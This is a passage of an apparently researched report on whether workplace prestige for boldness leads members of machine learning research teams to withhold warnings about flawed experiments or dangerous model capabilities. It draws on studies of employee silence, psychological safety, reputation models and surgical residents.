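# How prestige for boldness suppresses risk disclosure in machine learning research teams

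## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning research teams build and test artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Team members choose the data, run experiments, measure what a model can do and advise on whether it is fit to release. Much of what a company knows about a model's faults therefore starts with one person looking at a log file or a table of results. Others learn of a fault only if that person reports it, and reporting it can harm the person's relationships or standing at work. Organizational psychologists have studied these risks for decades, though mostly in offices, factories and hospitals.

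This report examines the claim that a boldness norm suppresses risk disclosure in machine learning research teams. A boldness norm is a shared expectation, found in some teams, that admired members move fast, sound certain and accept risk. Risk disclosure means telling people who can act that a model may be dangerous or that an experiment may be flawed. The claim consists of a sequence of four smaller claims.

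1. Boldness earns standing.
2. People therefore hide their doubts.
3. Those who do speak lose standing, or expect to.
4. Decision-makers discount the warnings that reach them.

Each link can fail on its own. A team may most admire the member who catches everyone else's bugs. It may admire boldness and still hear plenty of doubt, if its boldest members also announce what worries them. People may keep quiet for fear of losing standing, even though those who speak up don't lose it. And outspoken researchers do a company little good if the manager in charge of a launch has stopped taking warnings seriously. This matters for remedies, because teaching junior staff to speak up does not make a manager listen. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) note in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* that hospital staff who know of a problem often say nothing, and that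 others often ignore those who do speak.

The links also reinforce one another. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries about concerns they had kept from their bosses. A quarter mentioned futility, the feeling that speaking up would change nothing. So a decision-maker who discounts one warning may also discourage people from raising later ones.

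### Prestige and dominance

"Standing" covers both prestige and dominance, which psychologists keep separate. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) defined prestige as deference that people give freely, whereas dominance rests on force or the threat of it. They argue that because humans learn a great deal by copying, natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people to copy. Copying well requires spending time close to those people, so learners ingratiate themselves with them. Newcomers can then choose whom to copy by seeing who receives deference, which gives a further advantage to anyone who already seems popular.

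Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, illustrate the difference between dominance and prestige with two businessmen. Henry Ford II, who built up the Ford Motor Company after the Second World War, humiliated employees and would remind those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." The investor Warren Buffett has a reputation for steering decisions lightly, and business leaders travel to Nebraska for his advice. Cheng and colleagues also had strangers work on a group task and then rate one another. Both strategies brought influence, but people liked the prestigious members and did not much like the dominant ones. Dominance and prestige are strategies rather than types of person, so a teacher may frighten one pupil and be admired by another. In earlier ratings, the two qualities were almost uncorrelated.

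Silence under dominance needs little explaining. Ford's employees had good reason to fear him. The claim about boldness is odder, because it requires people to hold back when nobody is threatening them. What makes it plausible is a point in Cheng and colleagues' account of deference: people go along with the wishes of a prestigious person even when they disagree, because they want to keep their access to that person. One research engineer whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed explained a silence in nearly those terms: "This particular partner gives me access to a lot of information." The engineer did not want to lose favour. (A partner in a firm presumably has some power to punish as well, and most senior people in a research team will have both kinds of standing.)

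Prestige does not necessarily discourage disclosure. If a team admires someone who reruns a suspicious result three times, newcomers who copy that person will learn to be careful. Prestige may suppress disclosure when the admired habit is boldness. A new researcher usually cannot tell which of a successful colleague's habits produced the success, and may copy the air of certainty along with the technical skill. The claim that newcomers copy this certainty is an inference from the theory, and evidence on the first link would have to support it.

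### Voice, silence and psychological safety

Voice is speaking up at work, unasked, with an idea or a concern. Researchers divide it by content into promotive and prohibitive voice. Promotive voice is suggesting an improvement, such as a quicker way to clean the training data. Prohibitive voice, which includes risk disclosure, is warning of a harm or an error, such as a cleaning script that has been deleting the wrong files.

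The distinction between suggestions and warnings matters because listeners tend to treat them differently. Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh argued that colleagues readily see the good intention behind a suggestion, whereas a warning may put them on the defensive and sound like complaining or cynicism, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013). They surveyed 239 employees and their supervisors in China. Employees who felt safe about the consequences of speaking up were more likely to offer both suggestions and warnings, and feeling safe was the strongest predictor of warnings. A sense of obligation to improve things was a strong predictor of suggestions. If the same holds in machine learning teams, a team lead who hears many clever proposals can infer little from them about whether anyone would report a bad result.

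A boldness norm is also different from having bold people on the team. In *Psychometric Validation of the Dutch Version of the Promotive and Prohibitive Voice Scale*, Sijbom and Koen (2021) asked 149 Dutch employees how willing they were to take risks and how often they spoke up. Those more willing to take risks reported slightly more prohibitive voice (a standardised coefficient of 0.16, where 0 would mean no relation) and no more promotive voice. The effect is small and comes from a convenience sample describing its own behaviour, but it is some evidence against a crude version of the claim, that daring individuals are the ones who keep quiet. Giving a warning is itself a risk, and a daring person may be more willing to take it. A shared expectation about how an admired member sounds could suppress warnings from cautious and daring people alike.

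Silence means withholding a concern that one actually has. A researcher who says nothing about an error in a colleague's code is silent only if they noticed it, and others in a meeting cannot tell whether they did. Silence is also different from a low amount of voice. When Sijbom and Koen measured both in another group of 209 employees, the correlation between prohibitive voice and silence was −0.48, much weaker than one would expect if silence were just a lack of voice. A person can raise one concern and withhold another, so counting the warnings in a team does not show how many its members withheld.

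Researchers usually study silence by asking people about it, and the answers suggest that it is common. Of the 40 people in Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 34 had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and 26 of them believed that co-workers knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable about it. One man at a not-for-profit organisation mentioned "holes in the research process" that staff generally did not point out to project directors. Twelve people feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and nine feared retaliation or punishment. That gap of three people is far too small to show that reputation matters more than threats, and the interviewers recruited everyone from part-time management classes with a description of the study's subject. The interviews do show that people give fear for their image as a reason for staying silent, separately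 from fear for their job.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, without being punished or humiliated. In Edmondson's earlier study of how hospital teams handle medication errors, a nurse told her that mistakes with such toxic drugs are serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager." A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Because both nurses worked under the same formal rules, Edmondson treats safety as a property of the team. She distinguishes it from careless permissiveness and from closeness, since members of a close-knit group may be especially reluctant to disagree. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020)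 reports that in health care, low psychological safety is associated with silence even among staff who believe they have something useful to say.

"Risk" has two meanings here, which can be confused. Psychological safety concerns the risk of looking foolish or disloyal in front of colleagues, while a boldness norm concerns technical and commercial risks, such as using an untried method or launching early. A team can be fearless about these technical and commercial risks and still be quite afraid of looking foolish or disloyal.

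A team's confidence in its own ability is no substitute for psychological safety either. Edmondson reasoned that people will reveal an error if they believe that the others will not reject them and that the team can do something useful with the information. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, which includes talking about errors and asking for help. Once she controlled for safety, more confident teams did not do more of it. This is a correlation from one company, but it is a reason to doubt that a confident team will hear about its mistakes just because it could fix them.

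### Two kinds of bad news

A researcher may have two different things to disclose. One is a flawed experiment, whose result does not support the conclusion people draw from it. The other is a dangerous capability, which is a model's ability to do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks without help. The launch example, an invented case, contains both.

A company plans to release a new model on Thursday. On Tuesday a junior researcher, while checking something else, notices that questions from a well-known reasoning test also appear in the training data. The model may have memorised the answers, so the high score that the team lead has already shown to management may mean very little. The researcher then opens the logs of a test of whether the model can break into computer networks, and finds that someone stopped it after a tenth of the planned attempts.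 The launch summary lists the result of that test as "no dangerous capability found". The team lead is popular and admired for releasing models while other teams were still arguing.

The leaked questions are a fairly ordinary experimental flaw. The person most likely to notice such a flaw is whoever handles the data or tries to build on the result, often someone junior. The team lead is close by and can rerun the test on fresh questions and correct the score. The flaw is also easy to demonstrate, because the researcher can put the test questions and the training data side by side. But raising it is awkward because it reflects on somebody's work. Of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 15 mentioned feeling unable to raise the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, more than mentioned any other topic.

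The cut-short test is a harder case. It too is a flawed experiment, but it may be hiding a dangerous capability, and the researcher does not know whether the model has one. If the test ran only a tenth of its planned attempts, it shows only that the model failed that many times. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing such tests to estimate the upper bound of what a model can do, which a test that stops early cannot do. The people who notice a danger are typically specialists who run capability tests or deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, though Campos and colleagues expect that staff will discover some dangers by chance. The people who can act are further from the testing. A team lead can order the test to run again, but only a senior manager, or in the last resort the board of directors, can stop the launch.

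Campos and colleagues, who draw on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance, point out that the people who create and observe risks work several levels below senior management. Managers at each level have an incentive to report good news, so senior management may learn only a small fraction of what people at the bottom know. Campos and colleagues propose naming a senior "risk owner" for each risk, with separate advisers to challenge that person's decisions and auditors who are not subject to the team's peer pressure. Their paper describes how AI companies should work and does not measure how warnings travel inside one. But it does show that a doubt about the cut-short test might have to pass through several people by Thursday, any of whom could soften it without lying.

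### Evidence from other workplaces

Every measurement cited so far comes from outside machine learning. There is little direct evidence from AI companies, and most of it comes from staff surveys, so much of the argument has to rely on evidence from surgery and engineering. That evidence is used because the situations are similar. Surgical and engineering teams consist of experts who care about looking competent, have a steep hierarchy in which juniors depend on seniors for their careers, and work under time pressure. A study of surgical residents is relevant to hiding doubt in particular. Across the 26 hospital studies that Okuyama and colleagues reviewed, people's reasons for hesitating to speak up included fear of reprisal, worry about appearing incompetent and the expectation that nothing would happen. The junior researcher in the launch example might recognise all of these.

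The comparison with hospitals is weakest where it concerns harm. A nurse who sees a doctor about to give the wrong dose can picture the result, which may follow within the hour. Harm from a mistaken experiment or an under-tested model may come months later, to strangers, after many other people have made their own decisions, and may never be traced back. Okuyama and colleagues found that a perceived risk to the patient or organisation is a precondition for speaking up, and that staff speak more readily when the situation is clear. Both conditions are weaker for a researcher than for a nurse, so hospital studies may understate the problem. However, criticising results is part of a researcher's job in a way that correcting a surgeon has never been part of a nurse's, so a research team may tolerate doubt much better than an operating theatre does. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Evidence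 from hospitals and engineering is therefore a fair guide to how a warning can get lost, but not to how often that happens in machine learning.

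## Why bold people are taken to be able

The claim first requires that boldness earns standing. Colleagues rarely see ability directly, so they guess how good a person's judgement is from what the person predicts, how sure the person sounds and what the person is willing to try. Economists have worked out conditions under which it is reasonable to guess that bold people are able, but the same conditions give everyone else a reason to act bold. The evidence, none of which comes from machine learning teams, consists of mathematical models, experiments with students and online volunteers, and a survey of academics.

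### Bold estimates and good information

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates what they know, and later they become too reluctant to change course.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the exaggeration happens. Suppose a team wonders how much a new training method will improve its model. Let θ be the true improvement, measured from what most people in the field expect, so that θ = 0 means the consensus was exactly right. Before anyone runs a test, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, or N(0,1). A researcher runs a pilot experiment and sees a result s, where

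s = θ + noise,

and the noise has mean 0 and variance v. An able researcher runs clean pilots, with v = 1. A less able one runs messy pilots, with v = 9.

Neither researcher should take the pilot result at face value, because its variance is 1 + v, of which only 1 reflects real variation in θ. The best estimate of θ is therefore s/(1 + v). If both see s = 2, the able researcher should announce an improvement of 1 and the less able one 0.2. Since s has a standard deviation of √(1 + v), this estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + v), so an honest researcher typically departs from the consensus by about 0.71 if able and 0.32 if less able.

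Now add an audience that sees the announcement but neither the noise nor the truth. If everyone is honest, this audience is right to treat a large departure as a sign of ability. But then the less able researcher can pass for an able one by multiplying every estimate by about 2.2, announcing 0.45 where the evidence supports 0.2. This makes the estimates worse. The average squared error of the less able researcher's honest estimates is 0.9, and exaggeration raises it to 1.05. Someone who ran no pilot at all and repeated the consensus would have an error of 1, so the exaggerator is slightly less accurate than a person who knows nothing new. (The able researcher's error is 0.5.)

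Researchers can have reason to appear bold even if they aren't vain and no bonus scheme rewards gambling. Prendergast and Stole stress that their results come purely from other people learning about the manager's competence, not from how rewards are structured. An audience may come to expect exaggeration and discount what it hears, but this doesn't help honest researchers much because the audience will discount their estimates too. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a confidence "arms race" in elections, with each politician trying to display more confidence than their rivals. Researchers competing for one promotion might face a similar pressure.

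In the model, boldness depends on the size of a departure and not its direction, so an estimate of −0.71 is as bold as one of +0.71. A researcher could therefore also look able by announcing that everybody's favourite method is useless, or that a machine learning model is far more dangerous than people think. The model explains why people exaggerate whatever they have to say, but something extra, such as a boldness norm, is needed to explain why they would exaggerate promise and play down danger.

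### Why people stick to what they said

The later reluctance to change course follows from the same reasoning. Suppose each researcher now runs one pilot after another, each as noisy as the last, and honestly updates the estimate every time. The typical size of the change after the nth pilot is the square root of v/((n − 1 + v)(n + v)), which gives these figures:

| Pilot | Able researcher (v = 1) | Less able researcher (v = 9) |
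|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 2nd | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 3rd | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 4th | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.16 |

At first the able researcher revises their estimate more, because reliable evidence justifies a large change. From the fourth pilot on, the less able researcher revises more, because the able one is already close to the truth and has little left to correct. A large revision late in a project therefore suggests that the earlier information was bad, so a researcher who wants to look able will avoid making one. Early exaggeration makes this worse, since a researcher who announced 0.45 instead of 0.2 has a larger correction to make.

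Reporting a flaw in one's own experiment is a late change of this kind. Suppose a researcher tells the team in March that a new method gives a large gain, then finds in June that a bug in the scoring code produced most of it. The researcher knows the correction is sound, but colleagues learn that the March result was unreliable and may doubt the researcher's other results. The model predicts that the researcher will be tempted to leave the result uncorrected, even in a team where nobody would be unkind about the mistake. A colleague would have no earlier announcement to retract, but is less likely to find the bug than the person who wrote the code.

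Experiments give this some support. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, describe a 2009 experiment by Berg and colleagues in which people stuck to a choice that had turned out to be wrong. A wish to look well informed explained this better than a wish to be consistent for its own sake. They also cite Falk and Zimmermann (2017), who found that consistent choices earned a better reputation but could make decisions worse.

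The inference from a correction to low ability does depend on what the audience thinks ability is. In the model it is nothing more than having clean information from the start. Real colleagues may also value the skill of finding one's own bugs, and would then think better of the researcher in June. (Whether admitting an error actually damages a reputation is a question for a later section.)

### Committees that want to look competent

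Groups usually make decisions such as whether to release a model. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005; final version published 2007) shows how a shared concern for reputation can distort a group's decision, even though members could correct for individual exaggeration by questioning one another.

In the basic version, two experts decide whether to approve a project. On average the project loses a little, so without further information they should reject it. Each expert privately receives a report that the project is good or bad. An able expert's report is always right, while a less able expert's is no better than a coin toss, and neither expert knows their own ability. If the reports conflict, they cancel out, and the project still loses a little on average. The experts should therefore approve it only when both reports are good.

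The public sees the decision but never learns how the project turned out, or would have turned out. Two able experts always receive the same report, so a disagreement means that at least one expert is less able. If approval requires both experts' support, an approval shows that they agreed, while a rejection may mean either that they agreed the project was bad or that they disagreed. Approval therefore makes the experts look more able. If each expert has a two-thirds chance of being able before the decision, that chance rises to 77% after an approval and falls to 61% after a rejection, according to Visser and Swank's formulas.

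Experts who care enough about these percentages will sometimes approve a project when their reports on it conflict, even though they know it probably won't be worthwhile. In equilibrium they do this less than half the time, because the public knows they are tempted to approve and gives them less credit for it than it otherwise would. The public still gives more credit for approval than for rejection.

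Requiring a unanimous vote helps if the experts can't distort their reports to each other, perhaps because colleagues ask probing questions and can check the answers. Unanimity gives the deciding vote to the member who cares least about reputation. If the experts can distort their reports, the member who cares most about reputation will sometimes present a bad report as a good one, and for a committee of two the voting rule no longer makes a difference. A release committee whose members can all open the test logs is better placed than one that relies on a summary by the person who built the model.

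Visser and Swank illustrate this with the group that approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba under President Kennedy. The two officials from the Central Intelligence Agency, which had conceived the plan, presented it too optimistically. Others had serious doubts but mostly kept quiet about them. The historian Arthur Schlesinger later admitted that he hesitated because it might have seemed presumptuous for a college professor to contradict the heads of major government institutions. That sounds more like deference than like the calculation in the model, and Visser and Swank concede that their assumption about unseen outcomes fits the case badly, since the invasion collapsed within days.

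They also predict that members will show a united front once the committee has decided. A public disagreement would reveal that at least one of them is less able, but not which one, so the outvoted member has as much reason as anyone to hide it. A former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve said: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." On the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, only 8% of votes on policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. That low figure could mean that the members agreed, but Visser, Swank and Swank (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, found suggestive evidence in a case study of the same committee that members do conceal disagreement. They also argue that if a committee has to publish transcripts, its members will meet privately beforehand.

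For a machine learning company, the united front may matter more than the bias towards approval. The bias favours whichever decision is unusual, which need not be the risky one. If launching were the default and only two bad reports would justify stopping, then stopping would look able, because it would show that the experts agreed. In the launch example, where the release is already planned for Thursday, Visser and Swank's reasoning would if anything predict a bias towards delay. It supports the claim about boldness only where the bold decision needs stronger evidence than the cautious one, as an untried and expensive training run might. The united front forms whatever the committee decides, so outsiders will hear less about the members' doubts than the members heard from each other.

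### A laboratory test

Renes and Visser tested this model with 282 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Half of them sat on committees of two, and the other half, the evaluators, judged how likely each committee member was to have received high-quality information. A project gained 110 points or lost 120. Some committee members earned points only from the project, and others also earned up to 100 points from the evaluators' opinion of them. In some sessions, members could tell the evaluators how confident they were, on a five-step scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". The evaluators rated the members without knowing whether the committee had been right.

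As the model predicts, evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that took the risk. When members earned nothing from the ratings and made no confidence statements, approving the project raised their ratings by about 15 percentage points. When evaluators also heard how confident the members were, approval added only about 5 points, and saying "very confident" added 33 points compared with expressing doubt. Evaluators trusted such statements less when members earned points from the ratings, but "very confident" still added about 22 points.

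The prediction about decisions failed. Committees that cared about their ratings were predicted to approve about a third of the projects on which their reports conflicted, and committees that didn't care were predicted to approve none, but the two kinds approved such projects about equally often. A concern for reputation did change how members talked. When members stood to gain from the ratings, the share of "very confident" statements among those that evaluators saw rose from 28% to 71%, and the share expressing doubt fell from 8% to 3%. Yet in the committees' private chat, members misreported their information in less than 1% of cases.

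So these students were frank with their partner but sounded more confident to outsiders. If research teams behave the same way, a doubt the whole team has discussed may still be missing from its report to management. However, the evaluators weren't especially gullible. When they heard the statements, their average rating came within two points of the members' true ability, and about half the members let their private information affect how confident they claimed to be. Students playing for around €20 also had much less at stake than a researcher whose next job depends on a reputation, which may be one reason the decisions did not change.

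### When the truth comes out

All of this assumes that the audience judges people before it knows who was right. The incentives change if outcomes arrive quickly. In the pilot example, the exaggerator's squared errors are on average twice the able researcher's, and an audience could see this by comparing a long run of announcements with the truth. Similarly, a committee that approves projects on mixed evidence could be identified after relatively few failures. If two-thirds of experts are able, a project with two favourable reports succeeds 96% of the time, while one with conflicting reports succeeds half the time.

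Colleagues can quickly check a claim about a machine learning model's test score, but a claim that the model is safe may stand for months before anything contradicts it. A team that cancels a release may never find out what the model would have done, so the person who argued for cancelling can't point to an accident that the decision prevented. Exaggeration should therefore be riskier for claims about performance than for claims about safety.

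People are sometimes more forgiving of overconfidence than a rational audience would be. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) described how overconfident people in groups speak first, dominate the conversation and defer little to others. Other people often treat them as though they really were more competent. In three later studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), group members received clear, objective information about how well each person had done at the task, but still did not give the overconfident ones lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reviews both papers and contrasts this result with studies of witnesses and job applicants in which exposed overconfidence did reduce people's credibility.

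They suspected that the difference lay in how people had expressed their confidence, and tested this on 444 online participants. Each participant chose one of two men as a partner in a game of guessing emotions from photographs, with a chance of winning $50. Half the participants read statements in which one man was confident that he had beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The rest watched short videos in which the men mentioned only things like where they were from. One man spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke with assurance, while the other looked down and spoke timidly. Participants then learned that both men had scored below average, and chose again.

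At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident man. After they learned the scores, only 40% of the readers still chose him, compared with 67% of the viewers. In a repetition with 201 people and a harder task, 36% of readers and 66% of viewers chose him at the end. The pattern also held when women played the candidates.

Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. A written claim to have done excellently is either true or false, but nobody can say exactly what a person claimed by speaking loudly or sitting in a relaxed posture. They found that a confident manner did hurt people when it was clearly attached to a claim that others could check.

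When viewers learned the score of the man in the video, his average rating as a partner fell from 4.12 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, though he stayed ahead of the timid man, who fell to 2.45. He had claimed nothing about the game, so viewers had no false statement to hold against him. They were also strangers who saw one short performance, and colleagues who watch someone be wrong for a year may learn to ignore the posture.

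In a research meeting, a team lead can express confidence without making a claim that could later be disproved. When someone raises a worry about a model, the lead can smile and move to the next item. This conveys much the same thing as writing that the model has no dangerous capability, but the lead can later say they never ruled one out.

### Workplaces that prize brilliance

People presumably gain more by looking able where their colleagues value ability more. People in some fields believe that success requires brilliance, meaning raw intellectual talent. Andrea Vial's *An Emphasis on Brilliance Creates a Toxic Workplace Atmosphere That Discourages Women* (Route Fifty, 2022) lists philosophy, mathematics and economics among these fields. Machine learning researchers rely heavily on mathematics and may well share the belief, though that is a guess.

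In *An Emphasis on Brilliance Fosters Masculinity-Contest Cultures*, Vial, Muradoglu and colleagues (2022) asked whether people associate valuing brilliance with ruthless competition at work, which psychologists call a masculinity-contest culture. They surveyed 1,347 academics from more than 30 disciplines about the norms of their own fields, and ran experiments with a further 870 adults online. The more people thought that a field or organisation valued brilliance, the more they expected to find a contest culture there. Both men and women made this link, but it was particularly strong among women. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ruthless Competition, Top-Dog Cultures, and Too Few Women* quotes the researchers as describing "a competitive struggle for intellectual dominance".

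These studies recorded people's perceptions without observing their workplaces, and academics who dislike their field may describe it as both obsessed with brilliance and ruthless. The studies were designed to explain why women avoid certain professions, and did not count how many errors anyone reported. But perceptions can affect behaviour even when they are wrong. A new researcher who believes that colleagues are ranking one another by intellect has a reason to sound certain in front of them.

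## How people hide doubt to protect their reputation

A researcher who wants to look certain may still report a doubt if the matter seems serious enough. In the organisational psychologist Elizabeth Morrison's model, people weigh whether speaking up will achieve anything against how much it may harm them. Okuyama and colleagues based their account of hospital staff on her model. The evidence on how people weigh these considerations comes from trainee surgeons, health students and office workers, not machine learning teams.

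### The decision to speak

In its simplest form, the model predicts that a person will speak when

p × B > C,

where p is the chance that someone who can act will listen, B is the good this would do, and C is the expected social cost. All three are the person's own estimates and may be wrong.

B and C both depend on how sure the researcher is. Let q be the researcher's estimate of the chance that a flaw is real, and V the value of fixing a real one, so that B = qV. Speaking up always has a downside, d, because it interrupts the work and annoys somebody. Being wrong adds embarrassment, f, so C = d + (1 − q)f. A researcher who is less sure therefore expects speaking up to do less good and cause more embarrassment.

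Suppose the junior researcher in the launch example faces the invented values V = 100, q = 0.5, p = 0.6, d = 5 and f = 20. The expected good from speaking is 30 and the expected penalty is 15, so the researcher speaks. A boldness norm can change this decision. A team lead admired for never slowing down seems less likely to listen. When everyone else sounds sure, the researcher may trust their own reading of the logs less. The penalty for voicing any doubt also rises, partly because doubt can look like a lack of ability, as in Prendergast and Stole's model.

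| Situation | p × B | C | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boldness norm | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Lead seems less likely to listen (p = 0.4) | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Researcher is less sure (q = 0.35) | 21 | 18 | Yes |
| Doubt costs more (d = 8) | 30 | 18 | Yes |
| All three changes | 14 | 21 | No |

A norm can keep someone quiet through several mild pressures, none of which would have been enough alone. When this happens, the person may find it hard to say afterwards why they didn't speak up.

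Fixing the flaw also mostly benefits users and the company, while the harm from raising it falls on the researcher alone. That harm is presumably greatest for those with the most to lose. Milliken and colleagues cite older research suggesting that the employees who most filter what they tell their superiors are those hoping for promotion, but add that the evidence is inconsistent.

The researcher can also wait and gather evidence, which raises q and so improves both sides of the balance. Okuyama and colleagues describe nurses who collected facts and ran small tests before raising problems that were not urgent. That is sensible when there is time. But if the launch is on Thursday, a researcher who spends two days becoming certain may have a strong case too late for anyone to act on it.

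### Rules that people do not test

People rarely do such sums before a meeting. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argue that much silence comes from beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The idea came from interviews with more than 230 employees at all levels of a multinational technology company, as Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. Detert and Edmondson then used surveys to develop measures of five such beliefs:

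- People who created a process will take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not expose a problem in front of the boss's own superiors.
- One should tell the boss privately before raising anything in a group.
- Pointing out problems damages one's career.

All five would discourage the junior researcher. For example, the team lead has already shown the score to management, and the researcher has no solid data on what the model can do, which is the very problem.

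These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other known causes. They call the beliefs implicit because people apply them without checking whether they fit the situation. An employee may be able to state the rule about embarrassing the boss but not notice when they stay quiet because of it. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as finding that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. Employees who say very little might therefore honestly tell a manager that they aren't afraid to speak up.

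Such a rule may be correct, since some bosses do punish people who contradict them in public. But someone who always follows it never finds out whether their own boss would have minded.

Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn these rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues suspected that workplaces also shape them. For *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* (2021), they surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams in Portugal and found that about 23% of the variation in how strongly people held the beliefs was between teams. Teams with more open managers held them less strongly, but the general climate of the organisation made no clear difference. Employees who held the beliefs more strongly also reported more silence out of fear or resignation, even after accounting for the manager's openness. Because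 the survey took place at one point in time, it can't rule out that people who stay silent adopt the beliefs afterwards to justify themselves. The results suggest that a researcher's team lead matters more for these beliefs than the company's stated policy of openness.

### What surgical residents hide

The belief that one needs solid data before speaking can do a lot of harm where delay is dangerous. For *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, Patel, Martimianakis and colleagues (2018) interviewed eight junior and seven senior residents in general surgery, who are qualified doctors training in that specialty, at one Canadian teaching centre. Each interview lasted 60 to 80 minutes. The interviewer was a graduate student with no medical training, so that the residents would not be confiding in a superior. The residents felt pressure to be "all-knowing", "quick", "decisive" and "confident", although these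 expectations were largely unspoken.

Some residents invented facts to keep up this appearance. One admitted to guessing or making up answers, such as a patient's potassium level. Another told a senior surgeon that a radiology resident agreed with their reading of a scan, without having spoken to the radiology resident.

More commonly, residents stayed silent when they didn't understand something. They did this especially when they had just moved up a level, because they thought they should now be answering questions instead of asking them. Many planned to look up the answer later, and recognised that they learned less this way.

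Many residents also avoided calling for help. Some senior surgeons had told them to call at any time, but the residents worried that calling would look weak, and most felt they had to be certain before they called. One said that a resident might order scans and involve other departments, hoping to solve a problem alone, and then realise that the patient had been doing badly for six hours without the senior surgeon knowing. In terms of the decision rule, the resident was raising q while putting the patient at risk.

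Looking confident brought rewards. One resident said that seniors let confident trainees do more, "even if you don't have the skills to do it", and gave less to those who looked tentative or admitted to having done few cases. A senior resident with a good operation to offer recalled passing over the junior on call and phoning another, who was hard-working and "not calling you for everything".

This last account is better evidence than the residents' fears about their reputations because it comes from someone who gave out the reward. It also suggests how following the norm could make it seem justified, since the junior who doesn't ask for help gets more practice and may in time become the better surgeon.

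A senior surgeon could create this pressure without saying anything. A more experienced trainee was guiding a resident through a kidney transplant at a normal pace when the senior surgeon appeared outside the operating room. The trainee became nervous and told the resident to go faster. They put the kidney in upside down and had to take out all the stitches and start again.

Fifteen interviews at one centre can't show how many residents behave like this, and Patel and colleagues did not intend them to. The interviews also can't show that the boldness norm causes the behaviour, because nobody interviewed trainees in a specialty that tolerates doubt better. The theory of impression management, which describes how people control what they show others to appear as expected, shaped the interviewer's questions. The residents were often unsure whether the senior surgeons were judging them, and the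 researchers did not ask the surgeons. Still, people have little reason to invent stories in which they lie to a superior or leave a sick patient waiting.

Much of what the residents hid was their own ignorance, not a warning about someone else's mistake. A machine learning researcher who pretends to understand a method may miss a flaw as a result, but they have not withheld a risk disclosure. The six-hour delay is closer to withholding one, because the resident knew that something was wrong and did not tell the person in charge.

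### How often trainees stay silent

*Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* (Carrillo, Serpa and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how common such silence is in healthcare. The study surveyed 1,152 nursing, medical and psychology trainees, mostly in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Among the 771 with clinical experience, 88.3% had had a concern about patient safety in the previous four weeks. Over the same period, 37.9% had at least once said nothing when they saw a patient at risk, and 27.8% had withheld information that could have prevented an incident.

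However, 78.9% had also shared a safety concern with a supervisor or another professional. Together with the 37.9% who had stayed silent, that makes 116.8%, so at least 16.8% of the trainees had both spoken up and stayed silent within a month. This does not fit the view that some people are brave and others timid, but it fits the decision rule, under which the same person may speak up one day and stay silent the next as the stakes and the audience change.

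When asked what held them back from speaking up, 39% of respondents rated fear of a negative reaction from professionals or teachers as at least a moderate barrier. A third gave that rating to doubts about how to word the concern, and 30% to the belief that speaking up would harm their involvement with the hospital or clinic. Only 17% gave it to uncertainty about whether the patient was at risk. Fear of social consequences seems to have deterred more of them than doubt about the facts. Uncertainty may well rank higher in machine learning, where the harm is harder to see.

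Carrillo and colleagues also asked trainees to imagine a professional about to examine a surgical wound with unwashed hands and no gloves, and to rate how likely they would be to speak up. Those without clinical experience gave an average rating of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.4 among those with it. The difference is small, and the two groups differed in other ways, but it may mean that people overestimate their own frankness until they have faced a real superior. If so, AI companies should be wary of surveys that ask staff whether they *would* report a danger.

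The trainees' own professors circulated the survey, participation was voluntary, and trainees answered from memory. Carrillo and colleagues' figures show how common silence is among people low in a hierarchy, but not how much of it boldness norms explain, because the survey did not measure those norms.

### Norms that few people believe in

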